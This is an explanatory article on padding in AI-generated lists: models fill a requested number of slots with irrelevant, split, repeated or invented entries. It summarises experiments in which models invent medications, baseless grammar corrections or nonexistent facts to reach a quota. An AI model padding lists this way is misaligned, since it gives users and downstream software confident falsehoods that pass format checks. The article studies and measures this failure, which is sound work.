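# Padding in AI-generated lists when the prompt asks for a fixed number of items

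## What padding is and when a requested number causes it

Padding in an AI-generated list consists of entries that do not belong there and only make the list longer. It often appears when the prompt asks for a fixed number of items, such as five examples or at least three findings. If there are too few good items, the system may fill the remaining places with irrelevant text, weak items or invented ones. The padding is easy to miss because the list has the length the reader expected.

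*Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) gives an example based on a work email from the archive of the energy company Enron. The sender, Alan, asks a colleague what percentage of their time they expect to spend on "EGM matters", adds that the accounting group knows the answer will be a guess, and signs off. The prompt told a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to list all the requests in the email, using a form that required at least three entries. Alan had made one request. The model returned his question, the sentence about the accounting group, and "Thanks, Alan".

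Barali and Paudel picked this email because it shows the pattern clearly, so it can't tell us how often the pattern occurs. The example also shows why the pattern is hard to catch. All three entries are real text from the email, so a program that checked whether each entry occurs in the source would pass the whole list.

### Models, instruction tuning and schemas

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It writes an answer by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text so far. A list therefore has no planned length unless something in the text supplies one. After each entry, the model either starts another or produces the token that ends the answer.

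Instruction tuning is further training on requests paired with good responses. It turns a program that continues text into one that carries out requests. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after instruction tuning and found that the tuned models were more likely to end a list early.

A schema is a machine-readable description of the form an answer must take. Developers use one when another program will read the output. The common standard is JSON Schema, which describes data in JSON, a format made up of named fields and lists. Its keywords minItems and maxItems specify the minimum and maximum number of items in a list. In Alan's case, the schema set minItems to 3.

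A minimum of this kind can be shown or enforced. It is shown when a developer pastes the schema into the prompt, where the model can still return a shorter list. It is enforced when the decoding software, which picks each token from the model's predictions, blocks any token that would close the list too soon. Alan's email came with only a shown minimum, so the model could have ended its list after one entry.

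### Requested count, true count and forced slots

The requested count, *k*, is the number of items the prompt or form specifies, and the true count, *n*, is the number of items that qualify. When *k* is larger than *n*, the request leaves *k* − *n* forced slots, which are places in the list that no true item can fill. In Alan's email, *k* = 3 and *n* = 1, so there were two forced slots, and the model filled both.

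When *k* is no larger than *n*, there are no forced slots and the minimum is harmless. For example, an email with four requests satisfies "at least three". Consistent with this, Barali and Paudel found that showing a minimum did not lengthen the lists for documents that already held at least *k* items. When *k* exceeds *n*, no list can both reach the number and contain only true items. If *n* = 0, even a minimum of one leaves a forced slot. Usman (2026) built such inputs in *PhantomFill*, including a support ticket for a phone call that nobody had transcribed, with a form that required the customer's main complaints and a representative quotation.

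All this assumes that someone can determine *n*, which can be difficult. An email that phrases the same request twice, for example, could be counted as containing one request or two. Barali and Paudel had to write counting rules for such cases, and the rules did not settle all of them. When each researcher counted the skills in five job advertisements without seeing the answer lists, one matched the listed number on two advertisements and the other on three. For receipts, both matched on all five. A request like "ten reasons to learn the piano" has no answer list. The asker has a standard in mind, and an item below it is padding even if it is true.

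When a model lists items from memory, it may run short even though enough true items exist. One prompt that Ivgi and colleagues used began "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings". The rings have five colours, so twenty of the slots are forced regardless of what the model can recall. Another prompt asked for 25 manga by the artist Ryoichi Ikegami, and a model may be unable to recall that many of his titles. The slots it can't fill from memory are not strictly forced, since true items could fill them, but the effect on the model is much the same. Ivgi and colleagues argue that ordinary users regularly put models in this position by asking for several facts on a topic where the model has gaps.

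### What can go into a forced slot

The simplest response is to give only the one request. That is accurate, but a reader who expected three entries won't know why the other two are missing.

A model can also state that the list is short, with a note beside it or a placeholder such as "N/A" inside it. This is a form of abstention, which means declining to answer when there is nothing true to add. Models did this in several ways when given the ticket in Usman's experiment. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two Anthropic models, abandoned the form and explained in prose why they could not complete it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 kept to the form and wrote "no quote available" in place of the quotation, though it reported a mood for the customer in a field that offered only fixed choices. Claude Opus 4.8 returned a small data record of its own design, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason.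 Prose refusals are honest, but software built to read the form will treat them as a crash. Explicit statements of shortage seem to be uncommon when the model is shown only a minimum. Among lists from documents with too few items, Barali and Paudel counted 5.6% that flagged the shortfall without padding and 28.5% that stopped without flagging it.

The remaining responses fill the empty places in the list. The crudest is repetition. Ivgi and colleagues saw models run out of facts and list earlier ones again, either word for word or rephrased. A subtler method is to split one true item into two. Asked for at least five lines of direct speech from a novel passage that contained three, gpt-oss-20b cut two of the lines in half, which produced five entries, all of them genuine speech.

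A *weak item* is true or relevant but falls below the standard the asker would have set. It is the hardest kind of padding to identify, because two reasonable askers may disagree about whether an item is weak. It is also the most common kind in lists that have no answer key.

*Grounded padding* is text that appears in the source document but is not the kind of item the prompt asked for. Alan's sign-off is one example. Another is "SUB TOTAL" and "GRAND TOTAL", which Qwen3.5-9B listed as products from a receipt whose only purchase was an almond and chocolate cream cheese. In another of Barali and Paudel's examples, the prompt asked for at least five skills from a job advertisement and explicitly excluded technologies. Olmo 3.1 32B found one skill and added Java, Python, React JS and Redux to reach five.

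*Invented padding* has no support in the source or in fact. In one example, a medical case report named three medications but the required minimum was five, so Ministral 3 14B added a "coronary angiography contrast agent (if applicable)" and a sedative for a biopsy, also "if applicable". A human reader can tell from the hedge that these entries are guesses, but a program that stores them in a database would record two more drugs the patient had taken.

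### Why the comparison needs a request without a number

Padding is *quota-induced* only if the same request without the number would not have produced it. Models also list too many items when the prompt gives no number. In Barali and Paudel's main experiment, 34.5% of the lists ran past the true count when the model was given the same documents but no count. Those overruns are ordinary error, not an effect of a quota. "Thanks, Alan" is clearly padding, but showing that the minimum caused it would require running the same model on the same email without the minimum.

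The task in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) was to find mistakes in short passages by learners of English. One passage had four mistakes in its answer list. With no number in the prompt, GPT-4o reported a single valid correction, "theirselves" to "themselves". When the prompt stated that the passage had exactly six errors, the model repeated that correction and added five baseless ones, four about spaces that were not in the text and one about a missing article that the sentence did not need. Padding can exceed the number of forced slots whenever a model also misses true items. Here, with six errors requested (*k* = 6) and four real ones (*n* = 4), only two slots were forced, but GPT-4o wrote five bad entries because it never found the other three real mistakes.

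In the same experiment, an inflated number also made lists shorter. With no number in the prompt, GPT-5.4 reported on average 7.3 more errors per passage than the answer list contained. When the prompt overstated the count by two, it reported exactly two too many every time. The inflated number therefore shortened the list by about five entries, though a comparison with the answer list alone would suggest that it had caused two false errors. Because a requested number can shorten a list as well as lengthen it, measuring its effect requires comparison with a run that has no number.

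Such a comparison is cleaner when less changes along with the number. In the prompt without a count, Yang asked whether the text had errors, while in the prompts with a count, Yang stated that it did. Yang also tested a prompt that stated there were errors without giving a number, and GPT-5.4 still over-reported by 7.9, so the wording is unlikely to explain that model's shorter lists. Barali and Paudel's schema comparison is cleaner because the instruction stays the same in both runs and the schema that shows the minimum differs from the baseline by one keyword.

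### Whether a correct answer should reach the number

An obvious objection to calling padding a failure is that a model that gives three entries has done what the user asked. Barali and Paudel concede that their study partly measures this obedience. Their prompts say "List all the requests" but also set a minimum of three, which a model cannot meet with true entries when the email contains only one request. Before running the full study, they decided that a correct answer should follow the instruction to list the requests rather than the minimum, and they gave their reasons.

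One reason to put the instruction ahead of the schema's minimum is that the instruction concerns the document in hand, whereas a developer writes the schema once, for many documents, before seeing any of them. A minimum set in advance carries no information about how many requests Alan made. Another reason is that a padded list passes every format check despite being wrong, while a short list is correct data and a placeholder lets the next program detect that something is missing. The most decisive reason seems to be that if the minimum takes priority, any filler counts as a correct answer, including invented entries.

 

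That last reason is the hardest to dismiss. The one about timing is weaker because it depends on who chose the number. Someone who has read the email and types "give me the three requests" is mistakenly claiming that this email contains three. A list of one would be accurate but puzzling, so a useful reply would add that the email contains only one request.

Some schemas set a minimum list length in advance, though large minimums are rare in public ones. Barali and Paudel examined JSONSchemaBench, a collection of 9,542 real-world schemas, and found that 7.7% require at least one entry in some list of strings or objects. Only 24 schemas, or 0.3%, require two or more. A minimum of one does harm only when the document holds nothing to list. Barali and Paudel did not measure how often real documents fall below the minimum.

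OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command, in which each instruction has a level of authority and the higher level wins. That does not settle Alan's case, because the instruction and the schema arrived in the same message and so have the same level. But OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, tells a model to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, to look for conflicts between instructions, and to state its assumptions where the intent is unclear. It also makes honesty a default that only explicit instructions can override, and a minimum length is hardly an explicit instruction to make things up. Under these rules, the better answer to Alan's email is one request and a note.

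OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* similarly warns that a model will always try to fit the schema, which can produce hallucinations (confident falsehoods) when the input is unrelated to the schema. The guide suggests telling the model to return empty values or a set sentence in that case.

Sometimes, though, the asker does want *k* attempts. dottxt, a vendor of structured output software, gives the example of a schema that requires three to eight search tags for every article. No article has a true number of tags, and a loosely fitting third tag may still help somebody find it. Fiction is another case. In a *Model Spec* example, a user asks for made-up government statistics for a satirical article, and the document treats supplying them as correct because that user doesn't expect them to be true. A person who plans to check every entry by hand may also prefer a long list with some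 wrong entries to a short one that misses correct ones. Barali and Paudel's longest lists, produced under an enforced minimum, contained the largest share of the true items.

Their main measurement, at least, does not depend on how this argument is resolved, because it counts how many entries a stated minimum adds to a list, whether one sees those additions as following the instruction or as errors.

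## How padding is measured

Researchers measure padding by running the same task several times on material whose true item count is known, varying the number of items the prompt requests and including prompts that request no specific number. The extraction study by Barali and Paudel uses the fullest version of this design.

### The paired design

The experimenter starts with material whose true item count is known. Barali and Paudel used documents that people had annotated for earlier research, including emails, receipts, job advertisements and novels. They cut long documents into excerpts that each held a known number of whole items, producing 558 documents in nine sets. Most sets have 15 documents for each true count from zero to three, but the receipts and product reviews include no empty documents. Usman's empty inputs needed no annotation because their true count was zero by design.

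Existing annotations do not always give the correct *n*. When Barali and Paudel applied their own counting rules, the count changed for 135 of the 558 documents. To check whether the result depended on these corrections, they repeated the main comparison with the annotators' original counts, and the average effect changed by 0.01 of an entry.

The next step is to hold the document and the model fixed and change only the number. Barali and Paudel asked for one, three and five items, and did one run with no number. They also varied whether the number was a minimum in the schema, a maximum in the schema, or a phrase in the instruction such as "up to 3".

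For each document and model, the experimenter compares a list the model wrote when the prompt asked for a fixed number of items with the list it wrote when the prompt gave no number. This cancels out errors the model makes in both cases.

Two controls help separate the effect of requiring more items than a document contains from the effect of having any number in the prompt. One puts a maximum in the same part of the schema instead of a minimum, so the model doesn't have to reach the number. The other uses documents that already contain the required *k* items. If lists grow only when a minimum exceeds the true count, the requirement for extra items is the likely cause.

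A single pair can still differ by chance. Barali and Paudel set their models to pick the most likely token at each step, but the same prompt sent twice sometimes produced different lists. Up to 3% of repeated prompts on their own hardware, and up to 8% on a hosted service, produced one list that ran past the true count and one that didn't. Their main comparison averages over 7,272 pairs. They estimated its uncertainty by resampling whole groups of documents, such as all the excerpts from one meeting, because excerpts from the same meeting are likely to be similar.

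### The main measures

Suppose an email contains two requests and the prompt asks for at least five, so *n* = 2 and *k* = 5. The model returns both requests, two sentences copied from the email that aren't requests, and one invented request. When the prompt has no number, the same model returns both requests and one of the two copied sentences.

| Measure | Calculation | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
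| Length change | entries with the number − entries without it | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Over-count | whether the list has more than *n* entries | yes |
| Excess | entries − *n*, or 0 if the list is not too long | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Excess per forced slot | excess ÷ (*k* − *n*) | 3 ÷ 3 = 1 |
| Precision | true items listed ÷ entries | 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 |
| Recall | true items listed ÷ *n* | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.8 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.57 |

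"Entries" here excludes placeholders and repeats, so a model that writes "N/A" three times has not padded the list. For a whole experiment, over-count is the share of lists that have more entries than the true count.

The excess is three, but the length change is only two, because the model listed one stray sentence even when the prompt gave no number. The quota therefore caused only two of the three surplus entries. Dividing the excess by the number of forced slots makes requests of different sizes comparable. One surplus entry fills all of the forced slots when *k* is one more than *n*, but a fifth of them when *k* is five more.

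F1 combines precision and recall into one score that is closer to the lower of the two. The list without a number had a precision of 0.67, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.8. Asking for five items lowered F1 by 0.23. A source check would improve the longer list only slightly, because four of its five entries occur in the email and removing the invented one would raise precision from 0.4 to 0.5.

Precision and recall depend on deciding which entries are true, which is harder than counting them. Barali and Paudel wrote a program that matched entries to the answer lists, and tested it against 400 entries they had both labelled by hand. It was right about 98% of the entries it called true items, 85% of those it called grounded padding, and 69% of those it called invented. Their figures for how much padding is invented are therefore less certain than those for how many entries a minimum adds. Length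 change uses *n* only to pick out the documents with too few items.

Unreadable answers can distort measurements of list length. Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest model in the study, often wrote its answer inside a copy of the schema, where the scoring program could not read it. The program counted each unreadable answer as an empty list, so showing the model a minimum appeared to shorten its lists by 0.59 entries. Among pairs in which a more lenient program could read both answers, lists were 0.23 entries longer with the minimum, but that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change.

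Over-count doesn't rise when a list that is already too long gets longer. When Barali and Paudel raised a shown minimum from three to five, lists grew by 0.61 entries on average, but over-count rose by less than one percentage point. F1 can also understate padding when a model makes many other errors. Across all their documents, a shown minimum lowered F1 only from 0.53 to 0.49, while over-count rose by 21 percentage points among the documents with too few items. Recall and F1 are undefined for a document with no items to list, because calculating recall would mean dividing by zero. For those documents, Barali and Paudel report the share of outputs that list anything.

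### How average length can hide padding

Suppose a model is asked to list the requests in two emails, each of which contains two. When the prompt doesn't give a number, the model lists ten entries for one email and exactly the two requests for the other. When the prompt asks for five, it lists five for both. Asking for five has added three bad entries to a list that was correct, although the drop in average length from six to five looks like an improvement.

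In Barali and Paudel's experiment, putting the number in the instruction made lists shorter on average but increased over-count. On documents with too few items, each of five wordings of "up to *k*" shortened the average list by 0.61 to 0.85 entries, yet over-count rose from 34.5% to 42.7%. Five wordings of "exactly *k*" also shortened lists on average, and over-count reached 50.9%.

The distribution of lengths explains the difference. Under "up to *k*", the share of lists with more than *k* entries fell from 17.4% to 6.6%, while the share with exactly *k* rose from 5.6% to 24.0%. With the number in the prompt, list lengths moved towards *k* from both above and below. Some of the change may come from the wording, because these prompts also replaced the instruction to list all the items.

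Average excess also fell, from 2.41 entries to 1.58, because the very long lists had contributed most of it. So "up to *k*" reduced padding when measured by excess but increased it when measured by over-count. Someone who deletes bad entries by hand may care more about excess, since it determines how many there are to delete. Over-count matters more if a program uses each list without review.

### Count-F1 and its flaw

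Some evaluations compare only the number of reported items with the number in the answer list. Yang calls one such score Count-F1. It treats the smaller of the two numbers as correct items, any surplus as false ones and any shortfall as missed ones. For a list of *m* entries, this simplifies to:

Count-F1 = 2 × min(*m*, *n*) ÷ (*m* + *n*)

If *n* = 2 and a model lists two items, Count-F1 is 1 even when both items are wrong, whereas ordinary F1 would be 0. The two scores agree only when the list contains as many true items as its length allows, as in the email example, where both are 0.57.

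GPT-4o's answers on the passage with four mistakes show that Count-F1 can be misleading. When the prompt gave no number, GPT-4o made one valid correction, which scores 0.4 on both Count-F1 and ordinary F1. When the prompt claimed six errors, it added five baseless corrections. Count-F1 doubled to 0.8, because six is closer to four than one is, while ordinary F1 fell to 0.2.

An evaluation can produce the same distortion by including the correct count in the prompt. In Yang's proofreading experiment, Count-F1 was meant to test whether models found the right number of errors. Telling them that number raised Count-F1 by an average of 0.22 on 83 passages, but raised a score that checked the actual corrections, and gave precision more weight than recall, by only 0.04.

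Over-count has a milder form of the same weakness. It flags a list with more than *n* items, but when *n* = 2 it passes a list of two wrong ones. This matters less for measuring padding than for measuring accuracy in general, because Barali and Paudel use over-count when the requested number exceeds *n*, so any list that meets the request is longer than the true count.

### Measuring recall without an answer list

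Many questions have no complete list of answers, so *n* is unknown and ordinary recall can't be calculated. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing the true count with the number of facts a user would want. Its automated checker splits an answer into individual facts and searches Google for support for each one. The checker agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged the checker right in 76.

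The resulting score is F1@*K*, where *K* is the preferred number of facts. If *S* facts have support and *U* do not, then:

- precision = *S* ÷ (*S* + *U*)
- recall at *K* = *S* ÷ *K*, up to a maximum of 1
- F1@*K* = the F1 formula applied to these two numbers

With *K* = 5, an answer with two supported facts and nothing else scores 0.57. Adding three false facts lowers the score to 0.4, so the formula penalises invented padding. But adding three true but trivial facts instead raises it to 1. The formula also penalises an honest short answer whenever fewer than *K* facts exist. Adding one guess to the two-fact answer would raise its expected score if the guess had more than about a 29% chance of being right.

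The score therefore depends heavily on the choice of *K*. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) sets *K* to the number of claims in a task where the prompt supplies every claim the answer should include, so a complete and accurate answer scores 1. VeriScore, a related method, instead uses the median number of claims it finds in answers to the same set of questions. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) criticises this as a "semi-arbitrary constant" and reports the number of supported facts directly. It also rates helpfulness separately, so that a model cannot do well by supplying correct but irrelevant facts.

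### How current benchmarks score lists

Even when a list of correct answers exists, a program has to match each entry in the AI's list to the answer it is meant to be. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, used Wikipedia tables to build a benchmark of 9,045 factual questions, such as which films won a certain award between two dates. Each answer has three to ten items.

The scoring program compares the wording of every entry with every item in the answer list, then pairs them one-to-one to maximize the total overlap. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, decides whether each paired entry is correct, and any unpaired entry counts as wrong. Because each item in the answer list can be paired only once, repeating an item or splitting it in two doesn't raise a model's score. The resulting F1 scores correlated closely with those from human graders (0.965 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

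The benchmark also scores format, in a way that somewhat encourages padding. The prompt states that every answer has three to ten items, and a list with fewer than three gets a format score of zero. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran cite a question about Dua Lipa's award nominations that has four correct answers. A model listed two of them and nothing false, so its F1 was 0.67 and its format score was 0. A wrong third entry in the right layout would have lowered F1 to 0.57 but raised the format score to 1.

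Every question has at least three true items, so a list can always meet the minimum without false ones. But the benchmark penalises a model that can name only two and stops there, and it gives no credit for saying that a list is incomplete. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran included the minimum so that models could not earn high format scores with trivially short lists. They report format and F1 scores separately, which shows when a model does well on one and badly on the other. On the simpler questions, for example, Ministral 3 14B scored 76.2% on format and 10.4% on F1.

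Among models answering without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 over all questions, at 36.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 60.7% with extended reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 34.6% to 84.7% when it received the relevant Wikipedia page, which suggests that most of its errors came from gaps in knowledge. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily indicate padding. The benchmark has no run without the three-item minimum, so it can't show how many wrong entries the minimum caused. It may also count some correct items as errors, because each answer list comes from a single table that could be incomplete.

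*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) classifies an answer as "correct with extraneous answers" if it contains every correct item and at least one wrong one, such as a list of all eight planets plus Pluto. This category identifies answers that list too much, which a single F1 score cannot distinguish from answers that list too little. The benchmark's 900 questions require searching the web, and many call for a complete list without saying how long it should be. The category therefore records extra items in general, not specifically those added to reach a requested number.

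Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent listed every correct item but added surplus entries on 10.3% of the questions, compared with only 1.9% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Haiku's figure is lower because it seldom listed every correct item, not because it was better at avoiding surplus entries. Among answers that did include every correct item, about 13% of each system's answers had surplus entries.

Incomplete lists count as "partially correct" whether or not they contain wrong entries. GPT-4o's answer with one valid correction and five baseless ones would be classified this way. The category for extraneous answers therefore misses padding by models that fail to find all the true items, and those models may have the most slots left to fill.

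Multiple-choice questions allow a more direct test of whether models choose the right number of items. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *SATA-BENCH*, tested 27 models on 1,604 questions that each had at least two correct options. They report three measures of *count bias*:

- the average of the number selected minus the number correct
- the average size of that difference, ignoring its direction
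- the share of questions where the model selected the right number

Nearly all the models selected too few options, which is the opposite of padding. Llama 3.1 70B fell short by an average of 1.12 options per question, and OpenAI's o3 by 0.39. Xu and colleagues suggest that models get too much practice on questions with a single answer. The options are fixed in advance, so a model cannot invent one.

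The three measures together avoid the problem with average length. GPT-4.1's surpluses and shortfalls nearly cancelled out, leaving an average difference of only −0.04, which suggests almost no bias. But it selected the right number of options on just 45.5% of the questions, and the average size of the difference was 0.85. All three measures still share the flaw in Count-F1, because two wrong options count as the right number when two are correct.

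Xu and colleagues also told three of the models how many options were correct for each question. The share of questions answered with exactly the right set of options rose from 33.0% to 53.95%, while precision hardly changed. This score checks the options themselves, so the gain shows that the number helped the models find complete answers. When the researchers instead gave the average number of correct options across the whole benchmark, the share fell to 27.3%. A number in the prompt is useful when it is right for the question, so an experiment that tests only inflated numbers would miss this benefit.

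### Weak but true items

None of these scores can identify an item that is true and relevant but not worth including. When a list has an answer key, the score only reflects whether each item is on it. Gupta and colleagues give every correct item the same weight, and propose that future work distinguish core answers from peripheral ones. When there is no key, the usual test is whether a fact has support, so a trivial fact can pass.

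*Beyond Precision* (2026) comes closer by measuring how well an answer covers the facts that are important and relevant to the question, so an answer that omits them would score lower. But its precision score depends on whether outside evidence supports each claim. An answer that covers the important facts and then adds several minor but supported ones could still score well on both coverage and precision.

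A more direct method would be to rate every item against a stated threshold. For "ten reasons to learn the piano", the threshold might be that a reason could plausibly affect an adult beginner's decision. The experimenter would write this down before seeing any lists, collect lists from prompts with and without the number, and mix the items together. Raters would judge each item without knowing which prompt produced it or where it stood in its list, since either could influence their judgement.

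Suppose six of the ten reasons pass, and the same model, asked without a number, gives seven reasons, of which six pass. Asking for ten added three weak reasons and no good ones. If eight of the ten had passed, it would have added two good reasons and one weak one, which many people would accept. The comparison should include the number of good items and the number of weak ones, because the share of weak items alone doesn't show how many good ones the longer list gained.

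The procedure can partly follow Barali and Paudel's check of their matching program. Each of them labelled the 400 entries alone, without seeing the model, the requested number or the rest of the list, and they chose the same label for 92.5%. Raters would probably agree less often on the quality of a reason than on whether a sentence is a request. If two careful raters often disagree about which items pass, the threshold is too vague to support a claim about padding.

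A language model could do most of the rating if people checked a sample of its judgements. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that judging a whole list at once matched human grading poorly, which is a reason to rate items one at a time. Two versions of the same point could then both pass, so repeats need a separate check. Raters could also score items on a scale instead of marking them pass or fail. The experimenter could then report the amount of padding at several thresholds, and readers with higher standards could see whether the conclusion still held.

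## Lists recalled from memory: asking for more facts than exist

When a prompt asks for facts but supplies no document, the model has to rely on what it learned in training. In an early controlled test, Ivgi and colleagues prompted models for 25 answers to questions that had far fewer.

### The trivia experiment

The researchers wanted models to give wrong answers only because they had run out of right ones, so they looked for easy questions with short, complete answer lists. From nearly 300 candidates they kept 95, on subjects such as planets, halogens and the points of the compass. Each has at most 15 correct answers according to the paper's main text, but at most 10 according to an appendix. Every prompt, like the one about the Olympic rings, stated that there were 25 items and then started the list with "1." At least ten places in each list were therefore forced slots.

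The researchers tested four families of models whose weights anyone can download: Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Pythia is the most useful for comparing sizes because its eight models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and all learned from the same data in the same way. Most of the experiments used base models, which have had no instruction tuning. A base model seldom produces the token that ends an answer, so they also treated a list as finished when the model changed the subject.

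A program labelled each entry as correct, invented or repeated. A wrong answer counts as invented the first time it appears, even if it names a real thing that doesn't belong in the list, and as repeated after that. The researchers checked samples by hand and found that the program had processed more than 95% of them correctly.

### How accuracy changes down the list

In response to a prompt based on the false premise that the solar system had 25 planets, one model listed the eight real ones first, then Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, which are smaller bodies that orbit the Sun. It filled the last twelve places by cycling through the last four of those names.

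Most lists gave correct answers first, then inventions, then repetitions. One exception was a list of halogens that opened with caesium and neon, neither of which is a halogen, before fluorine.

To test whether the order could be chance, Ivgi and colleagues gave each entry a number: 3 for correct, 2 for invented and 1 for repeated. If a list follows the expected order, these numbers never rise. For a list of *m* entries, the test score is:

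ShiftScore = neighbouring pairs in which the number falls or stays the same ÷ (*m* − 1)

The formula in the paper has the inequality the other way round. This appears to be a mistake, because it would score a perfectly ordered list lower than a perfectly reversed one.

The list of planets has 24 neighbouring pairs and the number never rises, so its score is 1. Shuffling its entries at random would give about 0.67 on average. The researchers compared each list with 1,000 shuffled versions of itself. The real scores tended to be higher than the shuffled ones for all 14 models, both on the trivia questions and on a second set based on Wikipedia. If the order were random, differences this large would arise less than once in 100 million tries.

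The test detects whether similar entries are grouped together better than it detects which kind comes first. For example, the list of planets would still score 0.92 in reverse. Repetitions also come late partly by definition, since an entry can't be a repetition until the original has appeared. Charts showing the label of every entry in every list are better evidence that correct answers come before invented ones.

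Padding is harder to notice when the correct entries come first. Someone who checks the first five entries of a long list will probably find them correct and may then trust the rest.

### Larger models repeat less and invent more

The larger Pythia models gave more correct answers and fewer repeated ones than the smaller models, but also more invented ones. The OLMo and Llama 2 families showed the same pattern, as did single models over the course of training. Early in training, after 2 to 4 billion tokens, Pythia-6.9B mostly repeated itself. With more training, it gave more correct answers and more invented ones.

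A reader can easily spot and delete a repeated entry, but needs some knowledge of the subject to check a plausible invented one. A stronger model can therefore produce a better list whose remaining errors are harder to find.

Adding randomness to the choice of each token had a similar effect. Chat products often do this to avoid dull or repetitive text. With the added randomness, Pythia-12B repeated itself less but invented more answers and gave fewer correct ones. Ivgi and colleagues suggest that a random choice sometimes skips a correct answer that the model rated only slightly more likely than the alternatives.

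Instruction tuning also replaced repetitions with inventions, most clearly in the OLMo and Llama families. The exception was Llama 3 70B, which gave fewer correct answers, fewer inventions and fewer repetitions after tuning because it often ended the list early or changed the subject. The facts it did list were no more reliable than before, and the share that was invented rose slightly, so its lists had less padding only because they were shorter.

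The researchers also tried questions with no correct answer. They took 100 questions about real people and works and replaced each subject with a made-up name, as in "The following 25 manga were drawn by Haru Tanemura". No such artist exists, so *n* = 0 and all 25 places are forced slots. None of the models abstained. About 15% of the answers from Pythia models with under a billion parameters were inventions, compared with over 30% from larger ones.

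*PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark built on concepts that do not exist, found that models respond to these concepts much as they do to rare real ones, so a made-up artist may be a fairer test than it seems.

### Whether the number causes the inventions

The trivia prompts ask for 25 items and also state that 25 exist. A model may fill the list because it treats 25 as a requirement or because it accepts the false statement, and the output would look the same either way.

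Ivgi and colleagues removed the number from prompts, as in "The following colors are in the Olympic rings:", and the models still padded their lists. Repetitions fell from 16.4 per list in the smallest Pythia model to 9.7 in the largest, while inventions rose from 2.9 to 6.2. The largest model therefore wrote about 16 repeated or invented entries per list.

This shows that the requested number isn't the only cause of padding in these models, but it doesn't show how much padding the number adds. The averages compare small models with large ones, and the researchers did not report how removing the 25 changed each model's lists. Base models are also a poor guide to the number's effect because they have so much trouble stopping. Removing the number should matter more for a model that can end its answer.

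The same thing happened in ordinary prose. When Pythia models wrote biographies of very obscure people, with no target for length or number of facts, the larger ones stated more facts and invented more of them.

A second test still asked for 25 items, but for instruction-tuned models the researchers added a sentence asking for "facts you are sure of" and telling the model to stop when it couldn't recall any more. Nearly all of these models invented more facts with the added sentence than without it. The researchers tentatively suggest that this is because the models are "sure" of their inventions.

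The added sentence may also have strengthened the demand for 25 entries, because it began "Complete the following list" and the list that followed was still described as having 25. Some models filled more of the list than before, which is consistent with this explanation too. A prompt that asked for certainty without mentioning completion could have distinguished between the two explanations.

Base models can't follow such an instruction reliably, so they received examples instead. The prompt opened with three lists, each introduced as having 25 items but ending at the true number. The list of Mars's moons, for example, ended after Phobos and Deimos. Llama 2 and Llama 3 then often ended their own lists early and moved to a new subject, leaving up to 20 of the 25 places empty on average. Pythia and OLMo hardly changed and still invented more than seven answers per list. So a prompt can reduce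 padding in recalled lists, at least in some models, and some prompt changes also work when the items come from a document.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and most had no instruction tuning. Ivgi and colleagues add that commercial products may check answers before showing them, and that further training might teach models to hold back.

### Longer answers from GPT-4o

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, a more capable model that can follow a length instruction closely. They asked it for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, and varied only the requested length, from about 100 words to about 500.

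They measured precision with a fact-by-fact checker like that of Wei and colleagues, but theirs tried a Wikipedia page before searching Google. Its verdicts matched the majority vote of three human annotators on 89% of 786 facts.

| Requested length | Precision, biographies | Precision, other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 94.5% | 98.1% |
| 200 words | 92.2% | between the two ends |
| 500 words | 90.5% | 96.9% |

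The decline looks small, but longer answers also contain more facts. If a 500-word biography has five times as many facts as a 100-word one, it has more than eight times as many unsupported ones.

Under the same assumption, the second hundred words were roughly 90% accurate and the next 300 about 89%, so most of the drop seems to come early. One set of biographies shows a similar pattern by sentence, with precision of 97.1% in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second, and 90.8% over everything after the first. An opening sentence usually gives a name, a profession and a date of birth, which are the easiest facts to get right.

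Some of the decline may also come from the checker, which counts a fact as an error if it finds no support for it. Longer answers probably contain more details that are true but hard to find online. *LLMpedia* (2026) shows how much this can matter by separating false claims from unverifiable ones in encyclopaedia articles that GPT-5-mini wrote from memory. On subjects with a Wikipedia page, 1.2% of claims were false and 30.5% were unverifiable. The false share stayed below 2% as the subjects became more obscure.

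### Why the added facts were less accurate

Zhao and colleagues considered three explanations for the decline and tested each on biographies.

The first was *error propagation*, in which one mistake leads to others. If a biography gives the wrong profession, later sentences might describe a career that never happened. The researchers marked each fact as supported or unsupported and measured the correlation between the status of one fact and the next. It was about 0.1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was close to zero for facts further apart.

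They also deliberately introduced errors into the opening sentence, such as a wrong date of birth for Harrison Ford, and had the model continue from the altered version. Precision in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and over all the later sentences it rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%. A wrong birthday may be too minor to mislead the model about anything else, so this is weaker evidence about large early mistakes.

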